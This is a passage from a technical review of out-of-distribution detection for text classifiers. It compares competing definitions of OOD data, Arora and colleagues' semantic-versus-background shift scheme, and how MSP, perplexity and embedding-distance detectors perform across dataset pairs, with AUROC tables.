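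These terms describe collections of texts, and they often can't be used to classify a single text. In a year with unusually many negative reviews, each negative review is still ordinary. The slang review is OOD if *p* covers texts and labels together, as it does for Arora and colleagues, but not if *p* covers texts alone, and no detector could recognise the change from the wording. The names also vary. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) uses the general term "distribution shift" for what others call covariate shift.

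### New classes only

Lang and colleagues restrict OOD detection to unfamiliar classes. If a classifier has *K* classes, they add a class *K* + 1 for everything that belongs to none of them, and the aim is to find

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{I}\big(y\neq f(x)\big),\qquad y\in\{1,\dots,K,K+1\}$$

The indicator 𝕀 is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the system must label familiar classes correctly and recognise the extra class. A book review is not OOD in this sense, because its correct label is still "positive" or "negative". Lang and colleagues assign such cases to a separate field, domain generalisation.

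A developer can use this to decide what to do with each text, but someone still has to decide what the classes mean. A report about a flood belongs to the "negative" class if "negative" means any unpleasant text, but to class *K* + 1 if it means an unfavourable opinion. A movie review that only summarises the plot expresses no opinion, so it would be OOD even though it came from the same website as the training data. Adding a "neutral" class would make it ID.

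The restriction also leaves out some serious failures. Arora and colleagues trained a model on premise–hypothesis pairs from SNLI, and it reached 90.1% accuracy on SNLI but only 67.5% on RTE. Every RTE pair has a correct answer among the labels the model was trained to predict, so none is OOD under the *K* + 1 formulation.

### Whatever the model gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should reject exactly those inputs that the classifier *f* gets wrong:

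$$z(x)=\begin{cases}+1\ \text{(accept)} & \text{if } f(x)=y\\ -1\ \text{(reject)} & \text{if } f(x)\neq y\end{cases}$$

Averly and Chao would reject every input from a new class, since the classifier has no correct label to give it. They would reject any other input only if the model misclassifies it. They argue that this rule settles whether to reject data with a covariate shift, because it rejects the examples the model gets wrong and keeps the rest.

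Averly and Chao's rule changes which examples a detector should reject. Arora and colleagues' SST-2 classifier was right on 93.8% of SST-2 excerpts, 92.0% of IMDB reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews. Under the rule, a perfect detector would reject only the misclassified examples, which are 6.2% of the SST-2 excerpts, 8.0% of the IMDB reviews and 5.6% of the Yelp reviews. If IMDB and Yelp are instead defined as OOD, a perfect detector would reject all of their reviews and none of the SST-2 excerpts.

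Averly and Chao tested their idea on image classifiers and found that the best detection method differed between new classes, misclassified images with a covariate shift, and misclassified ID images. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes a similar target, "out-of-model-scope detection". Its experiments, also outside NLP, indicate that excellent OOD results can create a false impression of safety, and that ordinary OOD tests do not identify the best method for catching errors.

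Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those the classifier gets wrong fits the practical purpose of detection better than the other definitions, since developers mostly want to avoid wrong answers. But it drops the idea of a distribution, and "error detection" might be a clearer name for it. Retraining the classifier changes which inputs count as errors, so two detectors built on different classifiers are tested against different sets of errors. The definition also counts an input as in-distribution when the classifier guesses its label correctly by luck, which can happen half the time with two labels.

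### Domains, varieties and several meanings of one term

Researchers in NLP often say "out-of-domain" where others say "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Plank (2016), in *What to Do about Non-standard (or Non-canonical) Language in NLP*, pointed out that the field has no common understanding of what a domain is. She suggested thinking of a dataset as a region in a "variety space" with dimensions such as topic, genre and the social background of the writer. Book reviews would then be close to movie reviews in genre but further away in topic. This describes language more realistically than a yes-or-no label, but it gives no distance beyond which a dataset counts as OOD.

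Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that a single definition is the wrong goal because researchers use the term for several different things. They criticise the standard definition, which requires only a difference in distribution, and instead distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their progress is limited to certain cases. They offer a template for stating which shifts a study covers.

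### Three inputs under each definition

Suppose the movie-review classifier again receives the novel review, the flood report, and now a sarcastic movie review: "A triumph. I only fell asleep twice."

| Definition | Book review | News report | Sarcastic movie review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different source | OOD | OOD | ID |
| Zero probability | OOD unless a movie review could have the same wording | OOD unless someone could post it as a review | ID |
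| Low or atypical probability | Depends on the wording | Probably OOD | Depends on the wording |
| Covariate shift (for a collection of such texts) | Yes | No, because the labels don't apply | Yes, if sarcasm was rarer in training |
| New class (*K* + 1) | ID | OOD, if the labels refer to opinions | ID |
| Model error | Reject if mislabelled | Reject | Reject if mislabelled |
| Linguistic variety | Differs in topic, not in genre | Differs in topic and genre | Differs at most in tone |
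| **Do the verdicts agree?** | **No** | **Mostly** | **No** |

The definitions mostly agree about the news report, which resembles the inputs in cross-task pairs. They disagree about the other two examples, which seem more likely to reach a real movie-review classifier. The sarcastic review may also be the most likely to mislead the classifier, since "triumph" is a word of praise. But if a detector flagged this review in a test based on dataset pairs, it would count as a false alarm.

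### Different labels for the same pair

Several papers distinguish semantic shift, a change in the features that determine the label, from background or non-semantic shift, a change in other features such as style, but they disagree about which dataset pairs show which kind of shift. The table below uses the papers' own labels, except for all the entries for Lang and colleagues and the newsgroup entries for Chen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, which follow from their definitions.

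| ID and OOD data | Uppaal and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 | Semantic shift | Cross-task | Task shift, excluded | OOD |
| IMDB and SST-2 | Background shift | Non-semantic shift | Background shift | Not OOD |
| News Category and withheld classes of News Category | Same-domain shift | Semantic shift | Semantic shift | OOD |

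Chen and colleagues reserve "semantic shift" for new classes within the same task. They say cross-task pairs, such as sentiment data and news classification data, combine both kinds of shift. Uppaal and colleagues use "semantic shift" for pairs like newsgroup messages and movie reviews, and call new classes within the same task a "same-domain shift".

This affects what readers conclude about detectors. Uppaal and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour detector to embeddings from a pretrained model without fine-tuning it. The detector's AUROC was 100% on newsgroup messages and SST-2, which they list under semantic shift, but 81.6% on the withheld news classes. Chen and colleagues tested the same type of detector and reported an average of 78.7% for semantic shift. A reader who compared the two papers' results for "semantic shift" would think they contradict each other, but the results for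 withheld classes, 81.6% and 78.7%, are fairly similar.

Some dataset pairs are hard to categorize even within one scheme. Uppaal and colleagues list 20 Newsgroups and News Category as a semantic shift, although both cover politics and religion. 20 Newsgroups has a class for gun politics, so a HuffPost article about gun laws from News Category could belong to a class the classifier was trained on. Under the *K* + 1 formulation, that article would be ID, while a News Category article about cooking would be OOD.

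## Does it help to separate semantic shift from background shift?

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He sort OOD texts into semantic shifts, such as articles on an unfamiliar subject for a news classifier, and background shifts, such as restaurant reviews for a movie-review classifier. They argue that each type calls for a different detector. If they are right, a developer who knows which shift to expect can choose a detection method in advance.

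### From bacteria to text

The idea of splitting an input into semantic and background parts comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria. They trained a model on sequences from known bacteria, as one would train a language model on text. The probability it gave to a sequence barely separated known bacteria from new ones, with an AUROC of 62.6%. That probability depended heavily on the percentage of Gs and Cs in the sequence, a general property of a genome that is a poor indicator of whether the bacterium is new.

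Ren and colleagues therefore assumed that an input *x* has a background part *x*<sub>B</sub> and a semantic part *x*<sub>S</sub>, generated independently of each other, so that

$$p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

They suggested that in text, very common words could be the background and the remaining words the semantic part. To avoid having to split actual inputs, which they admitted is not always easy, they trained a second model on sequences with some letters replaced at random. This destroys the semantic patterns but leaves the general statistics roughly intact. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's. If both models capture the background equally well, the background cancels out. This score raised the AUROC to 75.5% for bacteria, and from 8.9% to 99.4% with pictures of clothing as ID and handwritten digits as OOD.

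Ren and colleagues counted an input as OOD only if it came from a new class, so they treated background as a nuisance to remove. Arora and colleagues also counted a change in background as OOD. Whether a detector succeeds can therefore depend on which definition is used. A perfect version of the 2019 score would not flag a restaurant review that differed from movie reviews only in its background. Ren and colleagues wanted that behavior, but Arora and colleagues would count it as a miss.

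### Why the two scores should fail on different shifts

Arora and colleagues represent a text by semantic features φ<sub>s</sub> and background features φ<sub>b</sub>, with no feature in both sets. They assume that

$$\begin{aligned}
p(x)&=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)\\
p(\phi_b\mid y)&=p(\phi_b)\\
p(\phi_s\mid y)&\neq p(\phi_s)
\end{aligned}$$

The semantic features φ<sub>s</sub> and background features φ<sub>b</sub> are independent of each other, and only the semantic features carry information about the label. A semantic shift changes the distribution of φ<sub>s</sub> between training and testing, and a background shift changes the distribution of φ<sub>b</sub>.

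Bayes' theorem then gives

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)}=\frac{p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(\phi_s)}=p(y\mid\phi_s)$$

The background terms cancel, so a classifier that knew the true probabilities would ignore the background entirely. MSP is the largest value of *p*(*y* | *x*), so it should miss a pure background shift. Perplexity depends on *p*(*x*) instead, and

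$$\log p(x)=\log p(\phi_s)+\log p(\phi_b)$$

contains both sets of features. It can reveal a background shift. When only the semantic features change, though, ordinary variation in the background may hide the difference.

The derivation's first step treats background and semantic features as independent among texts with the same label, which doesn't follow from the three assumptions. Suppose that half of all movie reviews use words of praise and half use words of blame, and that one in ten of each kind is sarcastic and means the opposite of what it says. Half of both the sarcastic and the sincere reviews are then positive, so tone alone doesn't help predict the label and qualifies as background. Words of praise indicate a positive review 90% of the time, so they qualify as semantic. All three assumptions hold, yet nobody could be sure how to label "A triumph" without knowing whether the writer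 was sarcastic. The conclusion needs the stronger assumption that the two sets of features are independent given the label.

### A simulation with 200 features

Arora and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data so that they would know the true probabilities. The data had 200 features and two classes, and each class followed a normal distribution in which every feature had a variance of 1. The semantic features had different means in the two classes, and the background features had a mean of 0 in both. The best possible classifier for this data gives every background feature a weight of zero.

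Suppose a version has one semantic feature and one background feature, and the semantic feature has a mean of 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. An example with a semantic value of 1 and a background value of 0 belongs to the first class with probability 0.88. Raising the background value to 5 leaves that probability unchanged but makes the density *p*(*x*) about 270,000 times lower.

For semantic shift, the researchers used 40 semantic and 160 background features and varied how many semantic features the ID and OOD data shared. MSP generally did better than the density. Both detected OOD data almost perfectly when the data shared no semantic features, and performed close to chance when they shared all of them. The 160 background features help explain the density's disadvantage, because they carry no information about a semantic shift but make the log density of ID examples vary with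 a standard deviation of about 9.

For background shift, the researchers moved all the background features by the same amount and varied how many of the 200 features were background. The density did better under large shifts, but MSP did not improve.

The description of the simulation defines *r* as the proportion of semantic features that ID and OOD data share, so *r* = 1 means no semantic shift. It then states that a larger *r* means a stronger shift. This slip doesn't affect the argument. The simulation illustrates the algebra but doesn't show that language behaves the same way, because its data satisfy the independence assumptions by construction.

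### The fourteen pairs

For the tests on real text, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to compute MSP and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model of similar size, to compute perplexity. Their printed formula for perplexity is the reciprocal of the usual one, so a text with a perplexity of 4 would score 0.25. This doesn't affect the AUROC as long as the code treats the correct end of the scale as out-of-distribution.

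They created semantic shifts by withholding classes. In News Category, the five most frequent subjects were ID and the other 36 were OOD. In DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia texts in 14 classes, the first four were ID and the other ten were OOD. For background shifts, they paired datasets built for the same task, three for sentiment and three for entailment, and used each dataset in a pair as ID and as OOD in turn.

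| Shift | ID data | OOD data | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | Oracle AUROC | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | News Category, 5 classes | Other 36 classes | 60.2% | 78.9% | 72.0% | – |
| Semantic | DBPedia, 4 classes | Other 10 classes | 75.4% | 88.8% | 99.6% | – |
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | 100.0% | −1.8 |
| Background | SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 99.8% | +0.6 |
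| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | 100.0% | −6.3 |
| Background | IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 100.0% | −0.1 |
| Background | Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 99.8% | −9.3 |
| Background | Yelp | IMDB | 86.6% | 61.8% | 100.0% | −5.0 |
| Background | SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 99.8% | −22.6 |
| Background | SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | 99.7% | −12.2 |
| Background | RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | 99.7% | +6.9 |
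| Background | RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | 97.0% | +2.2 |
| Background | MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | 99.7% | −4.4 |
| Background | MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 96.7% | −8.3 |

MSP did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background pairs, all except MNLI to RTE. Across the background pairs, perplexity averaged 87.9% and MSP 67.4%, a difference too large to dismiss as luck.

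The semantic half of the claim rests on only two pairs, however, and on DBPedia the order reverses when Arora and colleagues measure the error rate at 95% recall instead of AUROC. The twelve background pairs come from six datasets, so they are not independent tests. Perplexity's four best sentiment results all involve SST-2, whose excerpts are far shorter than the reviews in IMDB and Yelp. When IMDB and Yelp were paired with each other, perplexity's AUROC was 77.9% in one direction and 86.6% in the other.

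Direction matters even more for entailment. Perplexity reached 96.7% with SNLI as ID and MNLI as OOD, but only 75.7% the other way round. MNLI covers ten genres, so a language model fine-tuned on it probably assigns lower perplexity to unfamiliar writing. The difference between the two datasets is the same in both directions, but how easily a detector can pick it up seems to depend on how varied its ID data are.

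The changes in accuracy don't fit the theory well. If only the background had changed, an ideal classifier would have been just as accurate on the OOD data, but the actual classifier lost 22.6 points between SNLI and RTE. MSP had its highest AUROCs, between 75.6% and 85.9%, on the five pairs with the largest losses. It apparently can detect a background shift when the shift makes the classifier less accurate. Where accuracy did not fall much, MSP was often close to chance. That is hardly a fault in the classifier, since, as Arora and colleagues point out, a well-calibrated classifier should be confident about OOD texts it labels correctly.

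### What the oracle can do

The "oracle" in the table is a detector trained on examples of the same OOD data it has to find. Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80% of the test texts with their ID and OOD labels, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its input recorded which words each text contained, but not their order. Arora and colleagues intended the oracle to estimate the best achievable performance.

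The oracle scored between 96.7% and 100% on the background pairs. Vocabulary alone is therefore almost enough to tell these datasets apart, so similarity between the texts doesn't explain why a detector misses the difference. But a real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so it can't learn which words distinguish the datasets.

The oracle is not an upper limit. On News Category, it scored 72.0%, below the 78.9% of MSP, which was trained without OOD examples. The two halves of that dataset come from the same website, so they presumably share much of their style, and the OOD half spans 36 subjects. A linear model of word counts may be poorly suited to learning what those subjects have in common, while MSP only requires that RoBERTa assign no high probability to any of its five subjects.

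### Changing one thing at a time

Arora and colleagues ran two further experiments in which they gradually changed the size of a shift. In the first, they made ID examples by appending between 25 and 200 words of Wikipedia text to some SST-2 excerpts, and OOD examples by appending the same amount of text from online comments to others. The sentiment came from the same source in both groups, and perplexity detected the difference better as the added text grew longer. In the second, they started with 40 News Category subjects as ID and moved them to OOD ten at a time. MSP improved as more subjects moved.

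The first experiment is perhaps the best support for the scheme, since the researchers controlled exactly what differed between ID and OOD texts. The second has another possible explanation. Sorting articles into ten subjects is easier than sorting them into 40, so the classifier may become more confident about ID articles, which alone could raise the AUROC.

### Where both detectors fail

Arora and colleagues also tried eight sets of challenge data, which other researchers wrote to expose weaknesses in classifiers. One, c-IMDB, consists of movie reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. Another, HANS, uses templates to produce sentence pairs in which the first doesn't imply the second, even though they share most of their words, such as "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge". The other six come from a "stress test" for entailment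 models.

| ID data | Challenge set | Shift assigned by the researchers | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | Oracle AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS | Background | 98.3% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| MNLI | Negation | Background | 44.5% | 60.5% | 99.9% |
| MNLI | Length mismatch | Background | 19.6% | 51.6% | 100.0% |
| MNLI | Spelling errors | Background | 43.9% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| MNLI | Word overlap | Background | 42.4% | 61.7% | 99.8% |
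| IMDB | c-IMDB | Semantic | 53.5% | 63.7% | 77.5% |
| MNLI | Antonym | Semantic | 4.5% | 55.3% | 97.3% |
| MNLI | Numerical reasoning | Semantic | 27.5% | 75.8% | 99.7% |

The scheme implies that perplexity should do better on the five background sets, but it did so only on HANS. MSP did better on all three semantic sets, as expected, though its 55.3% on Antonym was only slightly above chance. The type of shift therefore predicted the better method in four of the eight cases, which is no better than guessing.

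A classifier can fail because it has learned a misleading cue. In training data for entailment, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words often follows from it, so a classifier may treat the overlap as a sign of entailment. In HANS, the overlap no longer indicates the right label, but the classifier remains confident. GPT-2's perplexity doesn't depend on the labels, and it detected almost all of the HANS examples because their template sentences are unusual.

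Small changes are also hard to detect with perplexity. The Negation set adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, and Word overlap adds "and true is true". The rest of the text is still ordinary MNLI, so perplexity barely distinguishes the modified examples from the originals. The oracle detects both sets almost perfectly because it has learned to recognize the added words.

The very low scores are due to repetition, which lowers perplexity. Length mismatch adds "and true is true" to the premise five times, and in Antonym and Numerical reasoning the two sentences share much of their wording. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector.

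An AUROC of 4.5% means that perplexity separates OOD from in-distribution texts well, but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the score, so that unusually predictable texts count as OOD, would give an AUROC of 95.5%. A detector based on typicality might have caught many of these predictable texts. The perplexity detector failed because it assumed that OOD text always has higher perplexity, and distinguishing semantic from background shift doesn't address that assumption.

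### When the background predicts the label

The scheme requires background features to be independent of the label, and in real collections they often aren't. Suppose 80% of documentary reviews in a training set are positive but only 30% of horror reviews are. If a review's wording is equally common in positive and negative reviews of each genre, the ideal classifier will assign it a 0.8 probability of being positive for a documentary and 0.3 for a horror film. Genre therefore affects *p*(*y* | *x*) and doesn't count as background. Calling it semantic instead would make a change of genre, a standard example of background shift, a semantic shift.

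Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They distinguish invariant features, which are essential to the label, from environmental features, which may merely accompany it. Their main classifier labeled birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and they varied how often each kind appeared against its usual background. The OOD images were scenes of land and water without birds.

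When backgrounds matched the birds 50% of the time, a detector based on the classifier's output accepted 59.9% of the empty scenes as ID, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. This rose to 74.4% when backgrounds matched 90% of the time, though results varied considerably between training runs. The classifier labelled 93.9% of the OOD scenes with water as waterbirds.

Arora and colleagues expect MSP to do well when the semantic content is new, as it is in these scenes. Ming and colleagues also tested MSP, and at a 70% match it accepted 74.7% of the scenes. A familiar background can apparently make a classifier confident about an input that belongs to none of its classes. The same could happen with text, which this experiment didn't test, if a sentiment classifier had learned to associate documentaries with praise and then received a documentary's plot summary.

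*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author (He) with the 2021 scheme, uses a definition that allows for such correlations. Under this definition, a feature is semantic if it relates to the label in the same way across different settings of a task. Other features are nuisances, even if they predict the label in one setting. Genre would be a nuisance if documentaries were mostly praised on one website and mostly criticised on another. This definition is better, but nobody can use it to separate the two kinds of feature from a single training set. They would have to compare several settings or already know which relationships will hold across them.

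### Who decides which shift it is?

Arora and colleagues recognise that a dataset pair can involve both shifts, and classify it by the one they consider more prominent. For example, SNLI and MNLI have three labels, while RTE has two. They accept that this changes the semantic information somewhat, but call the pairs background shifts because the task needs similar semantic features in all three datasets.

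That judgement is reasonable, but others might judge differently. "Undercooked" is a criticism in restaurant reviews and hardly ever appears in movie reviews, so going from SST-2 to Yelp changes the features that determine the label as well as the subject. The Negation set counts as background shift because its added phrase doesn't change the correct answer. But if "not" occurs more often in contradictions than in other MNLI pairs, the word is informative about the label and fails the formal test for background. c-IMDB counts as semantic shift even though every edited review is still either positive or negative.

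*BARLE* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tried to change the background automatically. It replaces words in training texts with others that a language model suggests, then trains a classifier to distinguish the altered texts from the originals. It turned "an extremely unpleasant film" into "an extremely sour odor", which preserves the negative sentiment. But it also turned "this disappointed by a movie in a long time" into "this follows by a break in a limited budget", which is still labeled "negative" although the disappointment is gone. To check the method, the researchers compared sentiment scores for the original and altered texts. The two distributions overlapped well, but they could do so even if many individual texts had changed meaning.

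The scheme is hard to refute because it has no independent test. MSP did better than perplexity on the shift from MNLI to RTE, although the scheme predicts the opposite for a background shift. The change in labels might make this pair more semantic than it looked, but the shift from SNLI to RTE has the same change in labels, and there perplexity did better by 15.9 points. Unless researchers classify pairs by a fixed procedure before running the detectors, they can explain away almost any exception this way.

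### Larger models and later tests

MSP detected background shift better when Arora and colleagues replaced both models with versions about three times as large. With IMDB as ID and Yelp as OOD, the AUROC of MSP rose from 67.1% to 74.5%, while that of perplexity fell from 77.9% to 75.5%, so perplexity's lead shrank from 10.8 points to one. On the withheld news classes, MSP hardly changed, from 78.9% to 79.1%. The gain with Yelp is the opposite of what we would expect if MSP misses background shift because a good classifier ignores the background.

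They speculate that the larger classifier represents some background features internally. If so, MSP's weakness under background shift depends partly on the model, not only on the type of shift. However, they tested only one pair of each type, and size has no consistent effect. When Chen and colleagues used distances between a fine-tuned classifier's embeddings, the larger RoBERTa made slightly more errors than the smaller one under both kinds of shift.

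Chen and colleagues also repeated the comparison of MSP and perplexity on four pairs of each type, adding tests on toxic comments and requests to dialogue systems. The averages agree with the 2021 results. Perplexity had the higher average AUROC under background shift (74.3%, against 65.5% for MSP), and MSP had the higher average under semantic shift (77.8%, against 61.0% for perplexity). But the ranking reversed on two of the eight pairs. With tweets as ID and Wikipedia comments as OOD, a background shift, perplexity scored 34.6% and MSP 48.8%, so both were worse than guessing. On the unfamiliar requests in ROSTD, a semantic shift, perplexity scored 85.1% and MSP 75.4%.

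Duan and colleagues report less favourable results. They concentrated on background shift, partly because they thought Arora and colleagues had called semantic shift rare in practice. That 2021 remark was actually about inputs meant for another task. The table gives Duan and colleagues' AUROCs for ordinary classifiers, before they applied their own training method.

| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP |
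|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | AG News | 59.6% | 69.6% |
| Amazon reviews | IMDB | 50.4% | 60.0% |
| Amazon reviews | SST-2 | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 91.9% | 75.6% |
| SST-2 | Amazon reviews | 87.5% | 74.4% |
| Amazon books | Amazon kitchen goods | 52.4% | 69.9% |
| Amazon books | Amazon electronics | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Amazon books | Amazon DVDs | 55.6% | 57.3% |

MSP did better than perplexity on six of the eight background pairs, the opposite of what the scheme predicts. Duan and colleagues still describe their findings as consistent with the earlier ones, but they base this on a different comparison, in which their training method helped distance scores more than it helped MSP. Part of the reversal could come from using the large RoBERTa for MSP and the small GPT-2 for perplexity. But on the first pair they also tried the smaller RoBERTa, and MSP still led by 70.7% to 59.6%.

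All three studies include the SST-2 to IMDB pair and use the same size of GPT-2. Perplexity had an AUROC of 97.9% in the first study, 91.9% in *BARLE* and 79.7% in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used 6,920 SST-2 training examples and Duan and colleagues used 67,349, which may explain some of the difference. Perplexity beat MSP in all three studies, so it is fairly safe to say that it works better for this pair, but the size of its advantage clearly depends on details unrelated to the type of shift.

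*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) looks like another counterexample, but it concerns a different quantity. It reports that perplexity is poorly suited to detecting OOD inputs in summarisation and translation. A summariser even had lower perplexity on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles than on its ID data. This perplexity measures how improbable the output is given the input, not how improbable the input is. Like MSP, it depends on the model's confidence in its answer, so its failure under a background shift fits the 2021 argument rather well.

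### A third type, or a matter of degree

Arora and colleagues recommend MSP for detecting semantic shift and perplexity for background shift. This advice is useful if a developer knows which type of shift to expect, such as requests for functions that an assistant lacks. Developers often don't know, so Chen and colleagues average two distance scores, one suited to each type of shift.

Arora and colleagues did not regard their two types of shift as complete. They describe the challenge examples in their abstract as "a different type of OOD data". They claim only that their categories explain many of the differences between the two methods, which is accurate for the fourteen main pairs. The challenge sets and the later exceptions suggest that one also needs to know how large the shift is, whether it makes text more or less predictable, and which cues the classifier has learned.

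Later researchers kept the distinction but often used it for a different purpose. Like Lang and colleagues, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) restricts detection to new classes, so the twelve background pairs would not count as detection tests. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, defines semantic shift as having no shared labels. The withheld news classes meet this condition, but c-IMDB does not.

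Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, question whether each example needs to go in one category. They compare the boundary of OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap, because some images from new classes closely resemble familiar ones. Their benchmark grades images by how far they differ from the ID data in meaning and, separately, in other respects. Most detectors improved as the difference in meaning grew, but some relied on it much less. Some also flagged images when only the other differences were large.

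## What do detectors respond to when the two datasets come from different tasks?

Arora and colleagues left cross-task pairs out of their experiments, so their results on fourteen pairs don't explain how detectors behave in the tests that most detection papers use. Two datasets built for different tasks usually differ in topic, length, format, punctuation and collection method at once. A detector can succeed by responding to any one of these differences, and its score won't show which one.

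20 Newsgroups is a common choice of in-distribution data. The table compares the average length of its messages with that of the texts a detector is supposed to reject, using figures from Chen and colleagues.

| Collection | Average length in tokens | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (ID) | 289 | Messages, often with quoted replies or signatures |
| RTE | 48 | A premise and a hypothesis joined together |
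| WMT16 | 22 | Sentences for translation |
| SNLI | 21 | A premise and a hypothesis joined together |
| SST-2 | 19 | Excerpts from movie reviews |
| Multi30K | 13 | One-sentence image descriptions |
| TREC | 10 | Questions |

A detector that flagged short texts ending in a question mark would catch much of TREC, and one that measured length would probably catch most of the rest. Neither would need to distinguish messages about motorcycles from messages about space, as the classifier must learn to do. Colombo and colleagues write of the classification datasets in their benchmark that "any pair of datasets can be considered as OOD". This is true in the sense that the texts come from different sources, but it doesn't establish which differences a detector uses to tell them apart.

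### RoBERTa without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues applied distance scores to RoBERTa without fine-tuning it. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data and a threshold that accepted 95% of its messages, the detector accepted none of the texts from SST-2, MNLI, RTE, Multi30K, News Category or CLINC150. Even with the best of their three fine-tuning methods, the detector accepted 24.8% of the RTE pairs.

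On IMDB, the seventh OOD dataset, the detector accepted 1.2% of reviews using Mahalanobis distance and 1.9% using nearest neighbours. IMDB reviews are much closer in length to newsgroup messages than the short texts in the table are. That may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if length helped the detector.

The method did far worse when the ID and OOD data were different classes from the same dataset, News Category. The table gives AUROCs for the model without fine-tuning and with ordinary fine-tuning on the ID labels.

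| ID data | OOD data | Untouched, Mahalanobis | Untouched, nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 92.2% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 99.6% | 96.7% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| News Category | Withheld classes | 55.0% | 81.6% | 87.7% | 92.5% |

With the Mahalanobis score and a threshold that accepted 95% of the in-distribution articles, the untouched model also accepted 93.9% of the articles from withheld classes, so it barely distinguished the two groups.

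Uppaal and colleagues explain this by measuring angles between embeddings. Before fine-tuning, the centres of two newsgroup subjects are on average only 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical message lies 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own subject. The 20 subjects therefore form one cluster, and texts from other datasets lie outside it. After fine-tuning for one pass through the training data, the centres are 91 degrees apart and a typical message is 20 degrees from the centre of its subject. This helps detect new classes from the same source. But the fine-tuned model also maps text from other sources towards the classes it knows, which places that text between the clusters instead of far away from all of them.

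The embeddings from the model before fine-tuning contain some information about the classes, but the distance score makes little use of it. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a final classification layer on top of the frozen model, they got 61% accuracy, compared with 86% when they trained the whole network.

With News Category as the OOD dataset, the detector rejected every article, including those on subjects that 20 Newsgroups also covers. The benchmark counts all these rejections as correct, which suits a developer who wants to reject anything that isn't a newsgroup message. But if the developer wants to reject only unfamiliar subjects, rejecting the articles on shared subjects is an error.

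### The ranking reverses within one suite of tests

Chen and colleagues compared the same two kinds of embedding on the eight dataset pairs they had used for MSP and perplexity, four for background shift and four for semantic shift.

With Mahalanobis distance, RoBERTa without fine-tuning had an average AUROC of 93.3% on background shift and 74.2% on semantic shift. After fine-tuning, it had 72.3% on background shift and 88.5% on semantic shift. Nearest-neighbour distance gave nearly the same pattern, so the reversal doesn't depend on which of the two distances is used. A paper that tested only one type of shift could therefore recommend either detector, depending on the type, and an average over both types depends on how many dataset pairs of each are included.

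The size of the effect depends a lot on the model and on how one turns a text into a single embedding. At a threshold that passed 95% of ID texts, untouched RoBERTa accepted 29.9% of OOD texts under background shift, but BERT accepted 60.6% and the larger RoBERTa 58.7%. Chen and colleagues normally used the embedding of a special token at the start of the text. When they instead averaged the embeddings of all tokens in the first and last layers, the share of OOD texts that untouched RoBERTa accepted fell from 70.7% to 47.5% under semantic shift and rose from 29.9% to 36.0% under background shift.

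A later result from Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023) doesn't fit the pattern. In *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, they fine-tuned BERT and used Mahalanobis distance to detect both types of shift. AUROC was 97.4% on the unknown requests in CLINC150 and 97.0% with IMDB as ID and Yelp as OOD, so fine-tuning did not ruin detection of background shift. However, they chose when to stop training by checking AUROC on a validation set that included Yelp reviews. Uppaal and colleagues had found that longer fine-tuning makes distance scores worse on cross-task pairs. In one of their tests on RTE, AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten. Ouyang and colleagues could use samples of the OOD data to stop at a good moment, but a developer normally has no such samples.

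### A detector that only counts words

A detector could ignore what a text means and flag it if its length is unusual for the ID data. With SST-2 as the ID dataset, this detector would accept an excerpt of average length (19 tokens) and flag an IMDB review of average length (230 tokens).

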